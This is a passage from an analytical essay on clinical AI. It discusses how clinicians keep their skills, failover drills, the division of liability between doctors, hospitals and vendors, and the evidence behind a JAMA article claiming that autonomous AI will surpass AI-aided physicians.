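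The main drawback of simulation is the time it takes. Suppose ten endoscopists each spend two half-days a year on it, when they would otherwise do six colonoscopies per half-day. The department would have to postpone 120 colonoscopies or pay for extra sessions. If the same ten people each did 50 real colonoscopies without AI instead, 72 fewer patients would have an adenoma found, based on the figures from the 685-patient trial. Most departments would probably find postponement easier to defend than missed adenomas, as long as nobody with worrying symptoms had to wait.

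A simulator course with many examples could help clinicians who no longer recognise flat polyps. Clinicians who still recognise them but search less carefully in routine work may do very well in the simulator and then return to the same habit. For them, regular feedback on their unassisted detection in real procedures might do more good. Trials have yet to test whether simulation refreshers maintain unassisted performance after clinicians start using AI.

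### Committing to a judgement first

Clinicians can practise on real patients by recording their own reading before they see the software's output. This has a clear advantage over turning the software off, because those patients still get the benefit of AI, but it doesn't suit colonoscopy.

A department without time for a full unaided reading of every case could require one for a random tenth of cases. Heart ultrasound departments may already have the time. Bennett and colleagues point out that many British centres have automated measurement built into their equipment and still book 45 to 60 minutes for each scan. In some of those appointments, staff could measure the ejection fraction by hand before seeing the automated result.

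Recording the first readings also continuously measures unassisted performance. In breast screening, though, cancers are so rare that it would take a long time to judge one radiologist. If six in every 1,000 women have cancer, 5,000 first readings would include only about 30 cancers. A radiologist who knows that the software will check her work may also search less carefully than she would without it.

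Medical schools are beginning to teach the same habit. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, describes guidance that students should think for themselves before checking AI. Teachers should also show them how to critique its output and ask them to reflect on how it helped them learn. The advice is sensible, but students can ignore it whenever they study alone. A hospital can enforce the habit by designing its software to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has entered her own. Nobody has yet tested whether either approach preserves skill over the years.

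### Protected unaided work for trainees

Experienced clinicians need enough practice to keep their skills, while trainees need enough to acquire them. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule practice sessions without any digital aids, in which trainees may accept some inefficiency and risk as part of learning. They do not cite a trial of such sessions.

Practising without AI is less efficient, which is acceptable, but it also puts patients at risk. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised detection among less experienced endoscopists by 7.6 points, so their patients have more to lose when it is off. A supervisor can prevent much of this harm. During a colonoscopy, she could watch the software's marks on a separate screen while the trainee searches unaided, and point out a missed polyp before the camera leaves that part of the bowel. The trainee would get immediate feedback, and the patient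 would still benefit from the AI.

It is less clear when trainees should start using AI. The ESGE curriculum expects basic competency in standard endoscopy first. *Training future endoscopists* (Herman, Dominitz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on American gastroenterology trainees, similarly proposes that trainees reach a benchmark for detecting polyps unaided before they use AI, followed by simulated use and gradual exposure. There is also some evidence for starting earlier. The Polish endoscopists who used AI during their training later found more adenomas when working without it than colleagues who had trained without AI, but there were only three endoscopists in each group.

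Both could be right if AI helps trainees who search for themselves first and harms those who wait for its marks. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning trainees to see the marks immediately, after a delay, or not at all, and later comparing their detection without AI.

El Tarhouny and Farghaly also recommend assessing how trainees reach a diagnosis as well as whether it is right. An examiner might ask a trainee to explain her reasoning and how the software influenced it. This takes longer than marking a multiple-choice paper, but it can expose a trainee who only copied the right answer. Supervisors may also need training, since trainees often know the technology better than they do.

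### Failover drills

A failover drill tests whether a department can work when the AI is unavailable or unreliable. That depends on staffing, access to records and knowing who is in charge, as well as on individual skill. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Parkview Health and some other American health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch the tool.

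When a kill switch stops the software, people have to do its work. In the MASAI breast screening trial, AI reduced reading work by 44%. A programme that had cut its staff by the same proportion could do only about 56% of the necessary readings during an outage. It would need an agreement with another hospital, extra paid sessions, or a rule for deciding which women could safely wait.

A column from the HFMA, an American association for healthcare finance staff, recommends that hospitals plan for losing AI as they do for losing electricity. Every hospital in the United States has backup generators and an emergency plan for power cuts.

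Drills should also include a faulty system that seems to be working. Trainers could enter invented patients into a test copy of the sepsis alert, make it miss several of them, and record how long staff take to notice and who switches it off. Using a test copy avoids putting real patients at risk. The hospital could repeat the drill every year and after any major staffing change, which would take each team a few hours. The drills would quickly expose problems such as a missing telephone number or a switch that nobody on the night shift is allowed to use. We don't yet know how much they improve care when an AI system really fails.

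### What hospitals reported in late 2026

In October 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that American hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The only evidence so far is what hospital leaders have told journalists, with no published results.

Sam Amirfar, chief medical and information officer of the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, requires everyone to be able to perform a task without AI before using an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This rule resembles the AMA's definition of a qualified human, but applies to everyone who uses the tool.

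Such a rule prevents never-skilling if somebody tests the staff. It can't prevent deskilling unless the hospital tests them again, because a doctor who could read a scan unaided when the hospital adopted the software may be unable to five years later. The rule also needs exceptions for software that performs tasks no person can do.

Banner Health, which runs hospitals in the western United States, focuses on trainees. Dyrda (2026) reported in September, in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, that it scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. This lets teachers decide which tasks trainees should first learn by hand, though teachers would still have to check later whether trainees had learned them.

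*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked at a conference in New York which skills clinicians need to retain. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said. Discomfort could be an early warning, but it is a poor measure of skill, because an uncomfortable doctor may still perform well and a confident one may not notice that her performance has declined.

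Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, was more relaxed. He recalled worrying that surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he said, better technology lets surgeons treat many of those complications without open surgery.

His example supports letting some skills lapse eventually, but patients who had complications in the meantime still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. Hospitals face the same timing problem with AI. Before a hospital stops maintaining a skill, it could check how often in the past few years staff have had to do the task without the software, and what would have happened to those patients if nobody had known how.

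## Who answers for a decision made with AI?

Even a well-tested system and well-practised staff will miss some diagnoses, and someone has to answer to the patients who are harmed. In its 2025 statement, the WMA says that final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician". Under "Liability", it also asks for clear legal rules that cover developers and healthcare organisations as well as physicians. It adds that accountability should be "shared and proportional" and should not default to "a single actor alone".

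The two clauses seem to contradict each other, partly because the WMA uses "accountability" in both. They are compatible if the physician's final responsibility is a professional duty and the parties share mainly legal liability. Moral blame is separate from both.

### Duty, liability and blame

A professional duty is one a doctor owes patients because she is a doctor, and she answers for it to her regulator. She can't transfer it to a supplier, and other people's duties don't reduce it. If a surgeon and an anaesthetist both forget to check a patient's allergies, each has failed completely.

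Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation, and a court can divide it among several parties. Suppose a court awards £100,000 for a missed cancer. It might order a supplier that hid a known fault to pay half, a hospital that never tested the software on its own patients to pay 40%, and a radiologist who read the scan carelessly to pay 10%. The radiologist would still be fully accountable to her regulator for her careless reading.

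Moral blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A radiologist who reports a scan as normal deserves no blame if the cancer was too faint for anyone to see. A manager who gave her far too little time to read scans may deserve a lot of blame, even if no patient ever sues him.

Regulators tend to define what doctors answer for more carefully than the WMA does. The General Medical Council's guidance, quoted by the British charity Patient Safety Learning (2026), makes doctors responsible for "the decisions they take" when using AI. In Ireland, according to Mondaq, doctors "ultimately remain responsible for their clinical decisions". Under either wording, a radiologist answers for how she reads a scan, but not clearly for a six-hour delay because software placed the scan at the bottom of her queue. The WMA's "always" makes that distinction harder to draw.

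The US Federation of State Medical Boards has published principles on who is responsible. According to Law360, the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld criticised them for making the physician "solely liable" for harm. The AMA prefers "shared liability". Ehrenfeld may have read too much into the principles, because medical boards decide who keeps a licence, while courts decide who pays damages. But a patient's lawyer could quote the principles in court, so strict wording about a physician's duty can still affect liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly. He also pointed to developers, but acknowledged obstacles to suing them.

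### Responsibility without control

Clinicians object to being blamed for AI systems that other people chose. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that relying on a clinician to supervise AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. In the article's main example, an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the result, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy, and she is exposed to blame if the software turns out to be right.

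Contracts can also shift responsibility to doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Medical associations insist that doctors make the final decision because they want to protect patients and professional judgement, but a supplier can put much the same requirement in a contract to protect itself.

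The public seems to share the suppliers' view. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. The researchers attribute this to the belief that human operators control how the technology is used, and conclude that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

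The objection doesn't justify releasing doctors from responsibility altogether. If a doctor could always blame the software, she would have less reason to look again at a doubtful result. Accountability might reduce automation bias, as Dratsch has suggested, but only in a doctor who has the means to check the software's results.

It is fair to hold a clinician responsible for an AI-assisted error when all of these are true:

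- She knew that software had influenced the case, and she knew its main weaknesses.
- She had time to examine the case herself.
- She had the skill to do the task without the software.
- She could reject the output, or stop and ask a colleague, without suffering for it.
- A competent colleague in the same position would probably have caught the error.

A clinician can't use ignorance as an excuse if she caused it herself, for example by skipping the training session on the software's weaknesses. She also has a duty to speak up when she knows that conditions are unsafe.

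### A false "normal" in thirty seconds

Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist two hours to sign off 240 chest X-rays, or 30 seconds for each. Software has already labelled most of them "normal", and she sees each label before she looks at the image. The software has missed a small tumour behind one man's heart. She glances at his X-ray, sees nothing wrong and accepts the "normal" label. Nine months later, another hospital finds the tumour.

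She did not have enough time. If a proper reading takes two minutes (an invented figure), the 240 X-rays would take eight hours. In two hours she could read 60 properly, and the other 180 patients would get no reading.

Her power to reject the label was also mostly formal. She could have clicked "reject", but she would have needed a reason, and she didn't have time to find one. She was skilled, but her skill was of little use at that speed. If the hospital had told her that the software often misses tumours behind the heart, she could have looked there first.

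In the NHS mammography experiment, even experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they could see its output. If something similar happens with chest X-rays, most competent radiologists in her position would also have missed the tumour.

Blaming her for the missed tumour would therefore be unfair. Most of the blame belongs to the hospital, which set the pace and chose to show the software's answer first. The supplier deserves some if it knew about the weakness and kept quiet. The radiologist is still responsible for signing 240 reports as if she had read every image properly, since the WMA's Code allows doctors to certify only what they have personally verified. She should also have told her department that the pace was unsafe. If she had done so in writing and been ignored, she would deserve little blame.

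She would have been responsible, despite the software's mistake, if she had had ten minutes for the X-ray, had known that the software missed tumours behind the heart, and had still accepted its label after three seconds because she wanted to go home.

An expert witness could easily misjudge the original case, because he would know that the X-ray showed a tumour and could study it for an hour. A fairer test would be to mix the image into a batch of 240, give several radiologists the same software and the same two hours, and count how many find the tumour.

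### The legal bind

*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a warning from Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that defends doctors, that a doctor who rejects AI advice that proves right could face a negligence claim. A doctor who follows bad advice may instead become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim. The problem is real, though Medical Protection has an interest in fewer successful claims.

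| | The software was right | The software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed it | The patient gets suitable care | A lawyer can argue that she failed to use her own judgement |
| The doctor rejected it | A lawyer can argue that she ignored a correct warning | She prevents an error, and probably nobody hears about it |

A doctor can be wrong without being negligent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test still applies to clinical negligence. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would have accepted what she did. A later case, Bolitho, allows a court to disregard that body's opinion if it has no logical basis. The endocrinologist who rejected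 the software's warning about a cyst would therefore have a good defence if responsible specialists would have read the scan as she did, even if the cyst later proved to be cancer.

It is harder to predict how a court would judge a doctor who followed the software. In *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*, Pye (2026) reports that medical defence organisations say faulty AI is no defence to a negligence claim and doctors should treat it as "just another tool". But doctors do rely on other tools, and nobody expects a GP to repeat a laboratory's blood test. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI. It expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately and used it in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether anyone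 disregarded its known limitations.

The best evidence on how juries might react comes from simulated American malpractice cases, which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% did in the cancer case. Bettelheim reports that both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

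Part of that difference is reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors also need to know how often such warnings are false. If 90 of every 100 flagged scans turn out to be normal, dismissing a flag is routine. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the system's error rate. A hospital that keeps local figures on that rate could therefore help its doctors as well as its patients.

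These results give doctors a reason to agree with the software. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may order another scan for every flag, even a weak one, which Bernstein calls "defensive medicine". If she accepts a false "normal", the software's agreement gives her some protection with a jury. Both effects weaken the independent judgement that the medical codes are meant to protect. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, but a radiologist with 30 seconds per image doesn't have time to do that. The results may not apply in England, where judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury.

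### Who pays?

Doctors employed by the NHS are less exposed financially than the phrase "liability sink" suggests. Clyde & Co says NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care when they use AI, which means a trust still owes the duty when somebody else does the work. NHS Resolution thinks claims are far more likely to be made against the NHS organisation treating the patient than against the developer. Its schemes cover staff who use AI to treat NHS patients in the course of their employment, even if they use it in ways the organisation has not approved. The schemes don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. In the X-ray case, the trust would probably pay, but the radiologist might still have to answer to her regulator.

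Clinicians outside such schemes have to arrange more for themselves. *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*, a guide from the law firm Browne Jacobson, recommends that clinicians tell their indemnifier when they use AI tools. Pulse reports that NHS England has warned GP practices that they "may still be liable" for claims arising from AI transcription software.

Making hospitals pay is fairer to doctors, and UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) argues that it would also encourage hospitals to choose, test and monitor AI responsibly. A hospital can change the software, the order in which results appear and the number of X-rays per session, none of which the radiologist controls.

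Recovering money from the developer is harder. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, people harmed by a defective product can claim without proving that anyone was careless. But Phillips explains that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. The Taskforce's draft statement suggested that the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge. A patient might therefore have a stronger claim if the faulty software came inside a scanner than if the hospital had bought it separately. The Law Commission plans to review the law. NHS Resolution advises organisations to require adequate indemnity cover from manufacturers and to write a clear way of recovering money into their contracts.

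In November 2026 the AMA called for American laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. One of its examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, when the physician may have no way to check what data the system received.

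The AMA's case is persuasive where use is compulsory or the fault is hidden. It is weaker if "as intended" covers any doctor who follows the instructions on the screen, because a doctor who had ample time and never looked at the scan could then claim protection. The AMA also wants AI tools to work at the treating physician's direction, and that authority is hard to defend if physicians aren't responsible for errors they could easily have caught. A law based on the five conditions above would protect the hurried radiologist but not a doctor who had time to check and didn't.

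Only four of 50 countries in a WHO Europe survey had liability standards for harm caused by AI, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). In October 2026, the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of its National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Changing the law of negligence would still require legislation or a court ruling.

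### Claims and complaints so far

NHS Resolution asks its members for early reports of potential claims involving AI because such claims are still "relatively novel". Its guidance does not include the number of such claims, and an early report would not establish that AI caused the harm.

There are figures for complaints to professional regulators, which the Health Service Journal published in July 2026 and Patient Safety Learning summarised.

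| | General Medical Council | Nursing and Midwifery Council |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 complaints about 8 doctors | 4 referrals |
| 2026, to about midyear | 6 complaints about 5 doctors | 1 referral |
| Known outcomes | Of the 2025 complaints, 6 closed at triage, 1 closed after investigation and 1 still under investigation | 1 referral sent to full investigation |

These are allegations of inappropriate AI use, and the summary mentions no sanctions. This reporting includes no disciplinary decision against a doctor for relying on AI or for rejecting its advice, although there may have been one that attracted no publicity. Doctors therefore cannot tell from the figures how a tribunal would treat a false "normal".

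### What should a doctor write down?

A doctor's notes are often the best evidence of what she knew and why she acted. NHS Resolution recommends recording how staff considered AI outputs and any reasons for following or overriding them. This is more even-handed than New Zealand's guidance, which calls for reasons only when doctors depart from the AI's advice.

A useful note covers the software's output, the doctor's own findings, whether she formed her view before seeing the output, her decision and her reason for it. It should also include what she told the patient and what would make her reconsider. The endocrinologist might write a note like this, with reasoning another specialist could check: "AI flagged nodule as highly suspicious. On my scan it is entirely fluid-filled with a smooth edge. No biopsy. Discussed the disagreement with the patient, who agreed to a repeat scan."

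A note such as "AI normal, agree" is much less useful, because a doctor could write it without opening the image. If the software changed her mind, she should record her original view and why she dropped it.

Doctors cannot write full reasons for every case. Even at 15 seconds per note, notes on 240 X-rays would take an hour, half of the radiologist's session. The WMA wants transparency about AI without extra paperwork. A sensible compromise is to require written reasons when the radiologist and the software disagree about something serious, when she changes her mind because of the software, or when a wrong decision could do severe harm. When they agree on a routine case, the hospital's automatic logs can record the software's output and the time she spent on the image.

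She should write the note at the time and put a date on anything she adds later. She should record any effect on a particular patient in that patient's record, and also report an unsafe workload through the hospital's incident system, where managers have to deal with it. A log that shows three seconds on one X-ray could count against her, but a log that shows the same few seconds on all 240 is evidence against whoever planned the session.

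## Should a doctor keep the final say if AI alone does better?

Arguments about who answers for an error usually assume that a doctor's final decision protects the patient. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, predicts that this will stop being true. Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the university, and two businessmen, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. If they are right, rules that give a doctor the final say, such as physician-in-the-loop, will eventually harm patients.

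### The argument, step by step

The article covers five "cognitive" tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Surgery and childbirth stay with people. The argument has four steps:

1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at the five tasks.
2. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, it is also better than doctors who work with it, because people who correct the software add errors of their own.
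3. The gap will widen, since AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it lose skill.
4. Patients are owed the better care.

The fourth step is a moral claim, and without it the other three would only be a forecast. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that AI will probably be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030, and perhaps much of it. In a passage that epocrates quotes, they write that the prospect is "unsettling but seems probable". They don't propose to remove doctors today. Emanuel says in an interview that health systems first have to settle regulation, liability and payment, and that AI will make mistakes just as doctors do (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

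Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, which he says he founded to prove that AI could outperform people at "the core cognitive work of medicine". Prasad, who has often criticised conflicts of interest in medicine, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. The conflict still matters, but the medical associations have an interest in the opposite conclusion.

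### Is AI alone already better than doctors?

The best-known trial, published in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. Physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Written cases make the task easier for everyone, and perhaps most of all for software, because someone has already talked to the patient, examined her and decided which facts to write down.

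Tanner reports that in a Harvard-led study, a later OpenAI model, o1-preview, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, recommending tests and managing cases. When it gave a second opinion on emergency cases at triage, it scored 67.1%, against 55.3% for the human comparison, according to a table in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). Low scores are unsurprising at triage, when doctors know least about a patient, but the model still fell short in about a third of cases. According to the supplement, most studies of this kind use simulated or neatly structured cases and don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

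#### MIRA

In the most ambitious simulation, an AI agent handled whole emergency visits. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, MIRA, which works inside a mock hospital record system. It questions a patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and schedules operations. A second AI system plays the patient and answers only from the history in a real patient's notes. The cases came from a Boston hospital and covered eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer.

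MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified specialists reached it in 78.1% of the same cases, and a second group of six physicians, four of them still in training, in 71.1%. MIRA also ordered 51.1% of the blood tests that the real patients had been given, while the specialists ordered 28.3%. Some of its lead may come from ordering more tests. Such thoroughness is a real advantage of software, but a hospital could get much of the same benefit by giving doctors the results of a standard panel of tests, which the simulation omitted by design.

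Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department had broadly matched the final one, so the doctors who treated these patients had been broadly right every time. That record can't fairly be compared with MIRA's score, because the selection guaranteed it. Still, the specialists in the study failed on cases that colleagues at the bedside had diagnosed broadly correctly. Typing questions to a simulated patient is presumably harder for a doctor than seeing a real one, and it suits a language model well. The selection also excluded patients who seemed to have one illness and turned out to have another, and a system meant to work alone would have to handle such patients.

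In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, MIRA admitted everyone who needed a hospital bed. It also admitted six of the 20 patients with a clot in the lung who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than sending home one who needs care, but it takes up a bed, which matters in a crowded hospital.

Ferber and colleagues do not share the JAMA article's conclusion. They think such agents should for now assist physicians, who would approve their recommendations, and they call for studies in real hospitals. No doctor worked with MIRA in the study, so the results can't show whether a doctor's veto would have raised or lowered MIRA's score.

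#### Other evidence in the JAMA article

Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describes two more of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite. In one, which used 56 complex cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did and spent 19.1% less on tests. But the physicians were not allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, a restriction no hospital would impose on a doctor with a difficult case.

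The other study is closer to practice. It compared software and physician recommendations for 461 real patients at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Judges rated the software's recommendation as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physician's in 67.1%. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The study covered simple complaints in virtual urgent care, and the judges were not blinded. The software also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. That is a good safety feature, but even this system would need clinicians to see those patients.

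### What happened to patients in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to real patients in a randomised trial at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. A language model built into the record system automatically gave 52 of them advice while they wrote their notes. The other 51 worked without it.

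Expert reviewers assessed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, clinicians were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main outcome, was slightly more common in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the comparison group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference.

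In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji uses the trial to reply to the JAMA article. He argues that hospitals have learned from efforts to improve care that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always help patients, and that most studies favouring AI measure such steps. That is a good reason to demand trials that measure patient outcomes, but this trial doesn't show that the AI failed, because it was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues put the likely effect between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Most of the patients had infections, and many would presumably have recovered under either plan. The model cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit would be worth having.

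| Study | Cases | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial, in Sánchez | Written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| o1-preview, in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* | Emergency cases at triage | 55.3% | Not compared | 67.1% |
| Ferber and colleagues | 311 simulated emergency visits | 78.1% (specialists) | Not compared | 87.8% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,347 real patients | 2.0% had treatment failure | 2.2% had treatment failure | Not compared |

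Only the GPT-4 trial compared all three arrangements, and it used written cases. The Kenyan trial measured patients' outcomes but never let the AI act alone. The first step of the JAMA argument is therefore well supported for written or simulated cases but unproven for patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol raised this objection on X. Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, but says a lack of rules on liability and payment has held such studies back.

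### Does a doctor's veto make AI worse?

The second step of the argument matters most for medical codes, because a doctor's review is supposed to remove errors. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one.

Suppose such a system handles 10,000 cases and gets ten wrong. A doctor who corrects five of those errors still does harm overall if she changes more than five of the 9,990 right answers to wrong ones, or about one in 2,000, and few people make so few mistakes. MIRA, however, was wrong in 12.2% of cases, which would be 1,220 out of 10,000. A doctor who corrected half of those errors could change up to 610 of the 8,780 right answers to wrong ones, about 7%, without doing harm overall.

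In general, a veto reduces errors when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* is the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The formula counts all errors equally. If a missed heart attack is far worse than a needless blood test, a doctor who catches heart attacks can be wrong quite often and still be worth having.

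The formula also shows that step two doesn't follow from step one. A doctor who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve its results if she is right more often than it is in the cases where she overrules it. In the MIRA study, the specialists would have been right in about 30 of the 38 cases the software got wrong if their errors were unrelated to its errors. A referee who always picked the right answer when either side had it would then have scored about 97%. No such referee exists, so the practical question is how close doctors can come to that score.

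#### The evidence on teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to Physicians Practice, adding AI to a person helped only where the person was better than the AI, and adding a person to a better-performing AI lowered its performance. The experiments covered many kinds of task and population, so the average may not hold for a particular clinic.

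*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed the same studies, attributes this pessimistic result to experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. A volunteer who uses a system for an hour has little chance to learn when it goes wrong, whereas a doctor who uses it for years might, but only if she finds out how her patients fared.

In a review of 52 studies closer to medicine, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinicians and the AI working separately, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. The JAMA article cites the finding that teams did not outperform AI alone, which is weaker than its claim that human review makes AI worse. If teams and AI alone are about equally accurate, human review takes time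 but doesn't reduce accuracy, and other benefits could justify it.

How people work with the software also seems to matter. According to a summary of the review in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

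The Kenyan trial offers some support from real clinics for the JAMA article's argument. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's "red alerts", which flagged something in the record as wrong or harmful. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284. Clinicians apparently left a lot of good advice unused. They may sometimes have had reasons that the record didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. The clinicians were also not physicians, although Physicians Practice reports that highly trained experts are the most inclined to distrust advice from algorithms.

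So step two is plausible when the system is very accurate and the doctor overrules it on weak grounds, but it is not an established general rule.

### Will the gap widen, and what are patients owed?

AI will very probably keep improving. MIRA did its planning with o1-preview, a 2024 model that newer ones have surpassed. The evidence for the other half of step three, that doctors will get worse, is mixed. Unassisted detection fell in the Polish colonoscopy study but did not fall significantly in the Norwegian one. Acting on step three could also make it true. If hospitals take doctors off a task because they expect AI to be better soon, the doctors will lose practice and the gap will grow, even if the AI hasn't improved enough to work alone.

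Similar forecasts have failed before. Theo Zanos, who leads health AI research at Northwell Health in New York, said at the conference Tanner covered that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted ten years earlier that software would soon displace radiologists. "Today we are lacking radiologists more than ever," Zanos said. But Hinton's mistake was about jobs, and a shortage of radiologists isn't evidence of whether radiologists or software read scans better.

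Step four is hard to reject, and it fits the view in the Tübingen essay that a doctor's freedom to decide exists for the patient's good. But a system can be better on average and still be worse for some patients, such as those with rare diseases. These patients are owed care that works for them, which could mean keeping a doctor involved in their cases even after doctors are no longer involved in the others.

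Many people have no doctor to turn to instead of AI. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. A rule that only a doctor may have the final say could leave some patients without care. Rajiva Gupta, the Delhi-area physician who wrote the Hindustan Times article, warns of the opposite danger, that people who can't afford a doctor will get AI-only care. The JAMA article rejects the idea, which it attributes to Robert Wachter's book *A Giant Leap*, that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". If the article is wrong, the poorest patients will probably be the first to get inferior care.

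### Which replies support a veto on every case?

The replies to the JAMA article defend two kinds of human control. One is a veto, which lets a doctor change any result before it affects the patient. The other is oversight of the system, in which people decide where it may work, check its results and can switch it off. Several good replies support only oversight.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked Axios whether anyone would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency department. Many people wouldn't today, but a patient with chest pain mainly wants to survive, and could reasonably change her mind if a trial showed that more people survived when the model treated them. Whyte also described medicine as "an art", which doesn't explain what the doctor would do better.

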